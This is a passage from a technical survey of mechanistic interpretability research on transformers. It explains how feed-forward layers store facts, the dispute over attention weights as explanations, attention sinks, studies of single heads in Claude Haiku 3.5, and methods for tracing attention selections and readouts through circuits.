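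The construction proves that a feed-forward layer can store facts efficiently as overlapping patterns, but not that trained layers store them the same way. Even the best version of the construction, which fits its weights to the data, needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent on the same facts, which suggests a difference. Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer is equivalent to a memory of this kind after correcting for correlations between units. The correction uses the same matrix $C$ as ROME, up to a constant factor. But the equivalence also holds for random weights, as long as $C$ is invertible.

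A feed-forward layer is easy to edit when its full contents are known. In a one-layer transformer trained on invented facts about books and authors, Garcia and colleagues replaced the whole feed-forward layer with one trained on a revised list of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the replacement scored 0.999 on a measure combining edit success, performance on paraphrases and side effects, while the editing method AlphaEdit scored 0.550. The comparison favours replacement because the transformer had learned to use a separate fact-storing layer and the researchers had the complete list of facts, neither of which is true for an ordinary language model.

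### Feed-forward layers without context

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, separate the memory from the rest of the model during training. Their feed-forward layers never read the residual stream. Each one receives only the embedding $x_0$ of the current token, so a layer of the model computes

$$x^{\text{next}} = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(X) + \text{FFN}(x_0)$$

The feed-forward output then depends only on which token is present, so researchers can compute it in advance for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and store the results in a table. The units are also easier to study because researchers can list every possible input. Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by the units they activate and found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places.

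They then halved the feed-forward outputs in a model with about a billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions they class as recall, fell from 51.6% to 31.7%. Accuracy on PIQA, which they class as reasoning, fell only from 70.2% to 68.0%. They conclude that these layers matter more for recalling facts than for reasoning.

Some of the other comparisons are weaker. WinoGrande, another reasoning test, offers two choices, and the intact model scored 52.3%, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose. The largest fall, from 36.1% to 10.9%, was on a test classed as recall, but that test asks for the last word of a passage, and the answer depends heavily on the passage itself. ARC-Easy and PIQA still differ after allowing for guessing, as the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance on ARC-Easy and about a tenth on PIQA.

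MemoryLLM shows that a language model can work with feed-forward layers that are literally lookup tables, but it predicts text less well. A model with 737 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. In larger models, moving three eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a linear layer that, unlike the lookup tables, reads the residual stream nearly closed the gap.

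The design also rules out the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed. GPT-J's tokeniser splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so a feed-forward layer in MemoryLLM with the same tokeniser would receive only "le" at the end of "Space Needle". It would give the same output for every other name that ends in that token, so attention would have to combine the pieces and supply the fact. An ordinary feed-forward layer can respond to the whole name because earlier heads have combined its parts.

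## What single heads respond to and write

Researchers label feed-forward units by the passages that activate them, but they can't label a head's hidden units this way because those units are positions in the context. Most researchers have therefore studied heads through their attention patterns, treating the positions with the largest weights as an explanation of the output. Researchers first argued over this practice in work on an older kind of network.

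### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Their main network did this in both directions and gave each word a vector $h_i$. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier used the average to make a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if the attention weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give different predictions.

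Neither was consistently true. On film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation between the weights and the gradients (how strongly the prediction responds to each word) was 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. Jain and Wallace also often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both.

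The formula makes such alternatives unsurprising. With two classes, the prediction depends on a single number,

$$\sum_i a_i\,(h_i \cdot \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the classifier's weight vector. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and its 179 weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for this sum and one for their total of 1. Moving weight between two words with the same $h_i \cdot \theta$ changes nothing. Such words may be common in a recurrent network, because each $h_i$ can contain information from the whole text. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network, in which a word's vector did not depend on its neighbours, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

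Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network computes its attention weights with trained parameters. Weights chosen separately for each text may therefore be ones that no trained network would produce. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. To find fairer alternatives, they trained whole networks to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. They then imposed weights from several sources on a simple network that sees each word in isolation. The table gives the simple network's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, on two sets of hospital records and two sets of reviews.

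| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful to a different network on all four tasks, while the alternatives matched them only on anaemia, so the original weights contain some information about which words matter. On two news datasets, though, a network with equal weights did almost as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can't explain much on tasks where the network doesn't need it.

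Later work didn't settle the question. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) describes a test that sets the largest weight to zero, rescales the others, and compares the effect with that of removing a random weight. In many cases, neither removal changed the model's decision. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention weights as explanations, but only after isolating the components of the attention matrix that affect the output. Both sides had mostly considered selection alone, but a weight's effect also depends on the vector it multiplies.

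### High weights that write little

Attention sinks show most clearly that attention weights are not a reliable measure of a token's importance. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used language models, although it usually carries little information about the text.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that each position actually adds to the output. Without bias terms, this is

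$$\lVert a_{t,i}\, x_i W_V W_O \rVert = a_{t,i}\, \lVert x_i W_V W_O \rVert$$

In the two-layer form, the size of a position's contribution to the head's output is the activation of its hidden unit, which is the attention weight, multiplied by the length of its output row. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a row of length 0.2 contributes 0.18, less than the 0.2 contributed by a position with a weight of 0.1 and a row of length 2.

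Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, whose input contains a separator token after each passage. Earlier researchers had found that separators receive very large attention weights, yet changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators contributed little because large weights tended to go with short rows. The rank correlation between weight and row length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The readout also reduces the influence of common words. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its row but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so an analysis of attention patterns alone would have missed this effect.

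Current language models have the same kind of sink. In five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the median length of the sink's value vector was between 5% and 30% of a typical value's length in the same head (*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*). *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the sink's key is also short. The key still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

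If the sink's value is close to zero, the sink acts as a gate on the rest of the head, like the learned term in the softmax of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that this gate equals one minus the sink's weight, so raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.95 shrinks the output to a tenth of its size without changing its direction. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* proves that a head with all its weight on one position can write nothing only if that position's row is exactly zero, because there are no other rows to cancel its output.

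A training experiment in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) supports the idea that values shrink because softmax heads must put unused weight somewhere. An ordinary model with 124 million parameters put 6.0% of its attention on the first position, where values had 42% of the usual length. A model with a learned extra term in the softmax denominator put 0.5% there, and the values had 99% of the usual length.

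However, the sink's contribution to a head's output is not always negligible. Mudarisov and colleagues found that its value vector tends to point slightly away from those of other tokens, with a median cosine similarity between −0.1 and −0.2. They also classified heads by which position most often made the largest contribution, measured as weight times value. This was the current token in only 5.8% to 17.2% of heads, depending on the model. In some models, the largest group was heads where the sink contributed most, because its weight more than made up for its short value vector. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that removing the first token can badly damage a model even though many of the heads that attend to it are dispensable.

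Measuring a head's readout is a more direct way to find inactive heads than measuring its weight on the first token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) includes the length of a head's output among its criteria, since a head that writes almost nothing is a candidate for removal whatever its attention pattern. But length doesn't measure direction, so two long outputs can cancel each other, and a short one can matter a great deal if later layers are sensitive to its direction. Researchers can't say what a head does without finding out what it matches and what it writes.

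### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for studying single heads over a broad range of texts. The tool shows where a head attends most strongly. It can also split an attention score into interactions between one feature at the current token and one at the attended token, and it splits the head's output in a similar way. The features come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder with ten million features. Luger and colleagues used the tool to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

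An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", the head attends to the earlier "B" and raises its probability. Luger and colleagues searched for such heads by measuring how much attention goes to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. In early layers, most of these heads copied literally, while heads in the middle layers also responded to looser matches, such as translations, antonyms, or "aunt" and "uncle".

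One of the looser heads matches rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream" and a later line ending in "gleam", it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest interaction was between a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. This selection is looser than in literal copying, but the readout was the same. A feature for "the current token is a line break" at the attended position led to a feature for "say a line break" at the current one.

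This example shows why it helps to analyze the two layers separately. The attention map shows only an arrow from "gleam" to a line break, which looks meaningless, and the head's output is an ordinary prediction of a line break. The rhyme is visible only in the features that produce the attention score.

An early-layer head was already known to help track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Over a broad range of texts, it also attended from later to earlier parts of years and long words. The tokeniser splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attended from "ability" to "interpret".

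Luger and colleagues collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where the head wrote most, and plotted them along their main directions of variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, which makes it unlikely that they are a single behaviour. A stronger test would be to build three heads that each perform one of the behaviours and together reproduce the original head, which nobody has yet done.

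Even a clear label can leave out part of a head's behavior. The examples suggested that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues inserted each year into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature interactions had revealed this cutoff.

A head can have several unrelated roles without superposition because it writes in many dimensions and can use different directions for different roles. A feed-forward unit has only one output row, so if it responds to both years and line breaks, later layers need the outputs of other units to distinguish the two.

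Anthropic's researchers had previously found a mid-layer head that attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. The texts that activated it most in the broader sample included sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. The plots of its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud.

In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, the readout always copied what the attended position held, but the selection varied much more. It matched key features for content that the model had marked as relevant with query features for being about to produce such content. Different tasks used entirely different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice was never active with the key feature for sentiment.

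To see whether these cues belong together, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features with similar keys. The closest ones also marked relevant content, although they were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. Keys have far fewer dimensions than the stream, so some features would have similar keys by chance, but those features would be no more likely than others to have related meanings. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single, general role, but they are not certain because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text.

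The fourth head often attended between names of places and people that didn't belong together. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each name five cities and claim that all of them are in a certain country, when one is not. The country token attended most to the foreign city in 98% of the sentences, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They also compared queries for countries with keys for cities, after subtracting the averages. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the sign of the similarity.

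The head thus seems to find the foreign city by giving the other cities low scores. This works because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If four cities score 2 points less than the fifth, the fifth gets 65% of their combined weight. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time, and they note that this method would miss rules that depend on competition among several keys.

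In ordinary texts, the pattern was much less clear. In one, about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The strongest interaction was between an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The word "a" itself was irrelevant, but an earlier head had attended from it to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written the Zambian features at "a".

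Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the weight to 0.08, and replacing it with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, reduced it to 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. So a mismatch between countries matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Ivory Coast attracted far more attention to "a" than most other foreign countries did. The case study also doesn't establish what this head writes.

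The "Ivory" example is a reason not to equate a hidden unit with a word. A researcher who saw only the tokens and the attention pattern could not guess why the head selected "Ivory".

### Behaviours spread over several heads

Several heads may also share one job. Researchers call it attention superposition when a layer spreads a feature over multiple heads, so that no single head makes sense alone. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic with the multitoken transcoder, a model designed to find such features.

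An ordinary transcoder works on one position at a time. A multitoken transcoder also moves information between positions, using the attention patterns of the original heads. For a version that predicts the output of an attention layer, we can write

$$\hat o_t = \sum_u \left(\sum_{i \le t} \Big(\sum_h c_{u,h}\, a^h_{t,i}\Big) f_u(x_i)\right) d_u$$

Feature $u$ has an activation $f_u(x_i)$ at each source position $i$. Learned coefficients $c_{u,h}$ combine the heads' attention patterns into one pattern for the feature, which determines how much of each activation reaches position $t$. The feature writes to position $t$ in a single direction, $d_u$. The coefficients can be negative, and many features combined positive attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one.

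Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had readable patterns. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads.

To test for attention superposition, they trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers took this as moderate evidence for superposition. In another experiment, a single sparse autoencoder trained on the values of two layers needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained separately, which suggests that some features also span layers.

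The single-head result may have a more ordinary explanation than attention superposition. If several heads all attend to the previous token but copy different information from it, a feature that depends on all of this information would need all of those heads, even though each is easy to understand by itself. In HeadVis, a year later, Anthropic's researchers still suspected that attention superposition occurs, but said they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

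Selection and readout may be difficult to study separately. Jermyn and colleagues trained a version whose features came from a sparse autoencoder that ignored where information would move. These features were harder to interpret than those of a transcoder that learned both together, and in most settings predicted the layer's output less well. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that where information moves and what moves are probably coupled in trained models. The formula still separates the two steps within a head, but the units that are easiest to interpret may combine a particular selection with a particular readout.

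Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. The team also tried to rebuild the attention scores from pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, but could not match the original patterns accurately with a reasonable number of pairs. Nearly all of the reconstruction came from about a thousand induction features, however many others were available. The team suspects that selection often requires matches in several dimensions at once.

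### Splitting the query-key space

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for such multidimensional matches directly. A researcher first chooses a property, such as being a fruit, and collects queries together with two kinds of keys. The keys $k^+$ match the query in that property and the keys $k^-$ do not, while everything else stays as similar as possible. The method then computes

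$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top} k^{+}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top} k^{-}\big]$$

Take queries and keys with two entries, where the first entry $z$ is 1 for fruit and −1 for vehicles, and the second has nothing to do with the category. Let $q = (z, s)$, $k^+ = (z, u)$ and $k^- = (-z, u)$. The difference between the keys is $(2z, 0)$, so

$$q^{\top}(k^+ - k^-) = \begin{bmatrix} 2z^2 & 0 \\ 2sz & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta C = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

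if $s$ is equally often 1 and −1, independently of $z$. The irrelevant entry has averaged out. In general, the rank of $\Delta C$ gives the number of dimensions that the head uses to match the property, and its singular vectors give the directions for queries and keys.

Lee and colleagues first trained small heads on artificial data with two hidden properties. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties. Exchanging the relevant parts of two keys then moved all the attention from one position to the other. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, they overlapped and the method no longer separated them.

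In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some heads pick out items of a requested category from a list. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, the match needed only one of the head's 128 dimensions per category. Swapping two keys' components in these five dimensions moved much of the attention, for example from a fruit to an animal. Swapping their components in five random dimensions had much less effect. Some attention did not move, so the head must also use other information.

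A second test used prompts that described nine objects in lettered boxes and ended with a question about which box held one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the order or by its identity. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. In these heads, matching by order usually used two or three dimensions, and matching by identity nine or ten. Swapping either the order part or the identity part of the keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

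One head can therefore select the same position for two different reasons, which its attention pattern doesn't show. However, the experiments measured how attention moved, not whether the model then named a different box. The method also finds only properties that a researcher thinks to look for. In the artificial data, the heads sometimes split a property into independent pieces, so even a match to a human category may not identify the model's own units.

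### Parts that cross head boundaries

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire and its collaborators, uses parameter decomposition, which doesn't assume that heads are the units of computation. The paper divides every weight matrix inside the transformer layers into a sum of rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. An auxiliary network estimates which parts matter for each token, and training favours parts that matter rarely. Removing any combination of the other parts should leave the prediction unchanged, so during training an adversary searches for combinations whose removal changes it.

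The researchers decomposed a model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. About 10,000 parts were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. In the query matrix, a part reads one direction of the residual stream and writes a vector that extends across all six heads. Leaving out position encoding and the constant scaling, the score in head $h$ is then a sum over pairs of parts:

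$$s^h_{t,i} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_t \cdot r_c)\,\big(m^h_c \cdot n^h_{c'}\big)\,(x_i \cdot r'_{c'})$$

The first factor is the activation of query part $c$ at the current token, and the last is the activation of key part $c'$ at the earlier token. Training fixes the middle factor, which measures how well the two parts match in that head. In the second layer, the decomposition found 15 query parts and 48 key parts, and the 720 pairs they form account for nearly all of the selection in six heads.

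One of these pairs produces attention to recent tokens, and both of its parts are relevant at more than 96% of positions. Most models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token, and in this layer one head gives that token about 60% of its attention. But removing the pair's query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part had no noticeable effect on that attention.

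The heads involved mostly read and wrote different information from one another. This makes sense because each head in this model can write in only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads with similar selections can together carry much more information from the previous token than one head could.

However, shared parts don't prove attention superposition. A part covers all heads by default, and training favors explanations that need few parts, so the method tends to merge heads that respond to the same direction. Each of these heads might still be easy to describe on its own. The ablation shows that they depend on a common query direction, but it doesn't show that they jointly compute something none of them computes alone.

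The decomposition is also imperfect. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and using only the parts estimated to matter for each token raised it to 2.94, a level the model had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing combinations of the supposedly unimportant parts did moderate damage when a short adversarial search chose the combinations, but longer searches found combinations whose removal ruined the predictions.

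Some selections were much more local. A query part in the same layer was active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems", but it usually affected attention only after "it", "there" or "here". This is because it matched two key parts, one active on "it" and another mainly on "there". Without a matching key earlier in the text, the query part can be strongly active and still have little effect on the attention pattern. The matches occurred mostly in one head and more weakly in another. They were also rather indiscriminate, since a verb late in a passage could attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

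## Tracing one prediction through selections and readouts

To explain a single prediction, researchers can start from its logit and work backwards through the components that contributed to it. Softmax makes this difficult in attention layers, because a change at one position alters the weights of all the others. Researchers usually solve this by freezing the attention patterns, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues.

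### Fixing the attention patterns

When its attention weights are held fixed, a head adds up constant multiples of $x_i W_V W_O$, so its output splits into one term for each earlier component that contributed to the context vectors $x_i$. Ge, Zhu and colleagues used this split to trace features through the 12-layer GPT-2 small, with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers (*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, 2024).

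At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the approach into attribution graphs. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. An error term supplies whatever the features miss, so on the chosen text the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model. They also hold the normalisation factors fixed. The nodes of the graph are tokens, active features, error terms and output logits. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $u$ has the weight

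$$A_{s \to u} = f_s\, w_{s \to u}$$

where $f_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to u}$ adds up every path from $s$ to $u$ through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. The score of a feature, before its activation function, is the sum of the edges that lead into it.

One graph traces how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the right letter in the right place, and those lead to a feature for "DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for one of these words, the features for its initial weakened. "National" had little influence in the graph. They think the word mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

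Across many pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. However, Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, so they could not detect effects that occur through changes in selection.

Such effects can reverse the sign of a contribution. In the worked example with three positions, softmax gave position 1 a weight of 0.26. Suppose that position's vector, $(1,0)$, includes $(0.4, -0.3)$ from an earlier component. The OV circuit swaps the coordinates, so the component contributes $0.26 \cdot (-0.3, 0.4) \approx (-0.08, 0.10)$ to the head's output. If the attention weights stayed fixed, removing the component would raise the output's first entry by 0.08. But removing it also lowers the position's score from 1 to 0.3, which shifts attention to position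 3. Once softmax is recomputed, the first entry falls by 0.06 instead.

For many texts, the selection is the main thing to explain. Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from a "Sally" feature at the earlier name to the "Sally" logit. This shows that heads moved the name, but not why they attended to it rather than another word. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in such cases. Researchers still fix the attention patterns in more recent graphs, such as those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), because doing so keeps the edges linear.

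### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Once both tokens' vectors are written as sums of features, a score splits into pairs of features, much as it split into pairs of rank-one parts in parameter decomposition. Ge and colleagues write it as

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{p,\,q} f_p(x_t)\,\big(d_p\, W_Q W_K^{\top} d_q^{\top}\big)\, f_q(x_i)$$

Here $f_p(x_t)$ is the activation of feature $p$ at the current token and $d_p$ is its direction in the residual stream. The bracketed term is the same for every text. If a hundred features are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms, so a researcher ranks them by size and examines the largest.

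Ge and colleagues applied this to an induction head in GPT-2 small. In a text that contains "WebM" twice, the head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The largest terms paired a "Web" feature at the current token with a "previous token is Web" feature at "M". In the readout, a single "M" feature at the attended position supplied 35% of the activation of the feature that predicts "M". In another head, the attention to square brackets came mainly from a bias term, so the head selected brackets regardless of the current token.

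Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call the expansion QK attribution and combine it with attribution graphs. To do so, they need to know which heads carry a given edge. This is hard when the two features are several layers apart, because a path can go through any one head or none at each layer. With 32 heads per layer, three layers already allow $33^3 = 35{,}937$ paths. Kamath and colleagues therefore put sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. The share of head $h$ in an edge from feature $s$ at position $i$ to feature $u$ at position $t$ is then

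$$a^h_{t,i}\; f_s\,\big(d_s\, W_V^h W_O^h\, d_u^{\top}\big)\, f_u$$

The head loading is the selection weight multiplied by the strength with which the OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. A drawback of this design is that edges through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so they may describe the model's behaviour only close to the chosen text.

Further training can reduce the number of selections that need explaining. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained to attend to few positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution in ten graphs took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in this version than in the ordinary model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features and list the feature pairs that contribute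 to each selection.

### Selections in Claude Haiku 3.5

In the "Aunt Sally" text, a small set of heads moves "Sally" to the second "Aunt". QK attribution suggests that these heads combine two rules, attending to any name and attending specifically to names of aunts and uncles. The second rule works only if the model has already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. Other heads do this by attending from "Sally" to the first "Aunt", mostly because a "first name" feature at "Sally" matches a feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

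Kamath and colleagues tested the account on the heads with the highest loadings, about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. This is good evidence about selection, because the intervention didn't change the values, and the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The intervention probably needed this many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

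One score can also depend on several independent matches. If "Aunt Mary Sue" appears earlier in the text, the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle separately match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. A single match on one combined property would also have produced large cross terms, so the head must be using at least two dimensions.

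In the antonym case, the model completes the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est' with "grand". A few heads carry the edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Reducing the "opposite" features at the current token, where they affect the attention scores, made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict synonyms of "petit" such as "faible". Reducing "adjective" features at the attended token had a similar but weaker effect. The inversion itself may happen in the readout. The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports heads, in models of various sizes and architectures, whose OV circuits map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south".

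Kamath and colleagues asked a model when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the heads that contributed to the answer "B", "correct answer" features at the attended tokens were matched partly with a bias term, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers reduced the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and added them to those of A or C, and they report that the results supported this mechanism. They could not trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from earlier tokens.

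The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* objects that such features can't be the whole explanation. If the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents the model from knowing which one is correct while it processes them. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still answered 91.8% of simple science questions correctly in this order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order. In three Llama 3 models, each tested on a different kind of question, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders. The author concludes that the main mechanism must be something else.

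The objection rules out correct-answer features only for prompts that start with the options, which isn't the usual order. The author concedes that both mechanisms might use the same heads. A head's weights allow many feature pairs to produce a high score, as HeadVis later showed for a multiple-choice head in the same Claude model.

In another case, the selection itself seems to contain the answer. When prompted for a yes-or-no answer to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model outputs "Yes", and with "red" it outputs "No". With "yellow", one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana", and with "red", a different group does. Both groups read fairly similar features at "banana". A banana–yellow pair raises the first group's scores and lowers the second's, and a banana–red pair does the reverse. The first group writes a feature for plausible properties, and the second writes one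 for discordant statements. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". In the two-layer form, the first layer makes the comparison and the second writes the result.

QK attribution explains the score at one position, but not how the other positions' scores affect its attention weight. For scores of 2, 0 and −1, the first position gets a weight of 0.84. If the second score were 4, the first position's weight would be 0.12, although the explanation of its score would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of all positions, but have no automatic way to find the cases where a low score matters. They also leave out the effect of position. If a text mentioned several names with titles, a model should often attend to the most recent one, and the features of the two tokens alone may not explain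 how it does that.

### Including the competition

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) addresses the first gap by differentiating softmax. Let $c_i = x_i W_V W_O \cdot d$ measure how far the row that position $i$ writes points in a target direction $d$. The head's total effect in that direction is $S = \sum_i a_i c_i$, and the derivative of softmax given earlier leads to

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(c_i - S)$$

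Raising a position's score therefore helps only if that position writes more in the target direction than the head's weighted average. These derivatives sum to zero, so a component that raises every score by the same amount correctly gets no credit.

But a derivative describes only small changes. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$. The derivative for the first score is $0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.01$, so the match seems almost irrelevant. Yet if the first position lost its high score altogether, nearly all of the output would disappear.

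ACC++, a method that Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, propose, handles such cases better. It builds on Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, who split a score using the singular value decomposition of the QK circuit. Leaving out bias terms and scaling,

$$s_{t,i} = \sum_k (x_t u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(x_i v_k)$$

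where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are paired directions for the current and the attended token, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the match between them. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest group of terms that together added nothing to the score. They usually had 20 or fewer left, and often just two or three.

ACC++ treats every combination of an earlier component and one of these directions as a possible cause. It estimates each one's effect on the attention weight after softmax by averaging the derivative over a range of changes instead of using a single point. It then removes the strongest causes one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. It applies the rotary encoding to the token vectors before the analysis to include position. Traces of one task in Gemma 2 2B averaged 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method.

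Franco and colleagues had a language model describe what each of these signals responds to. The descriptions identified the signal's strongest contexts significantly better than random ones for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but for only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The method also can't trace back through feed-forward layers, so it can identify a layer that caused a selection but not what made the layer write that signal.

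### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers often compare tracing methods on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should predict "Alice", the name that occurs only once. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small that perform this task. They used path patching, which replaces the signal between two components with its value from a different prompt and measures the effect.

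Previous Token heads supply Induction heads with information about neighbouring words. Induction heads and Duplicate Token heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice. S-Inhibition heads bring this information to the end of the prompt. Name Mover heads, which copy a name to the output, then attend less to "Bob" and more to "Alice".

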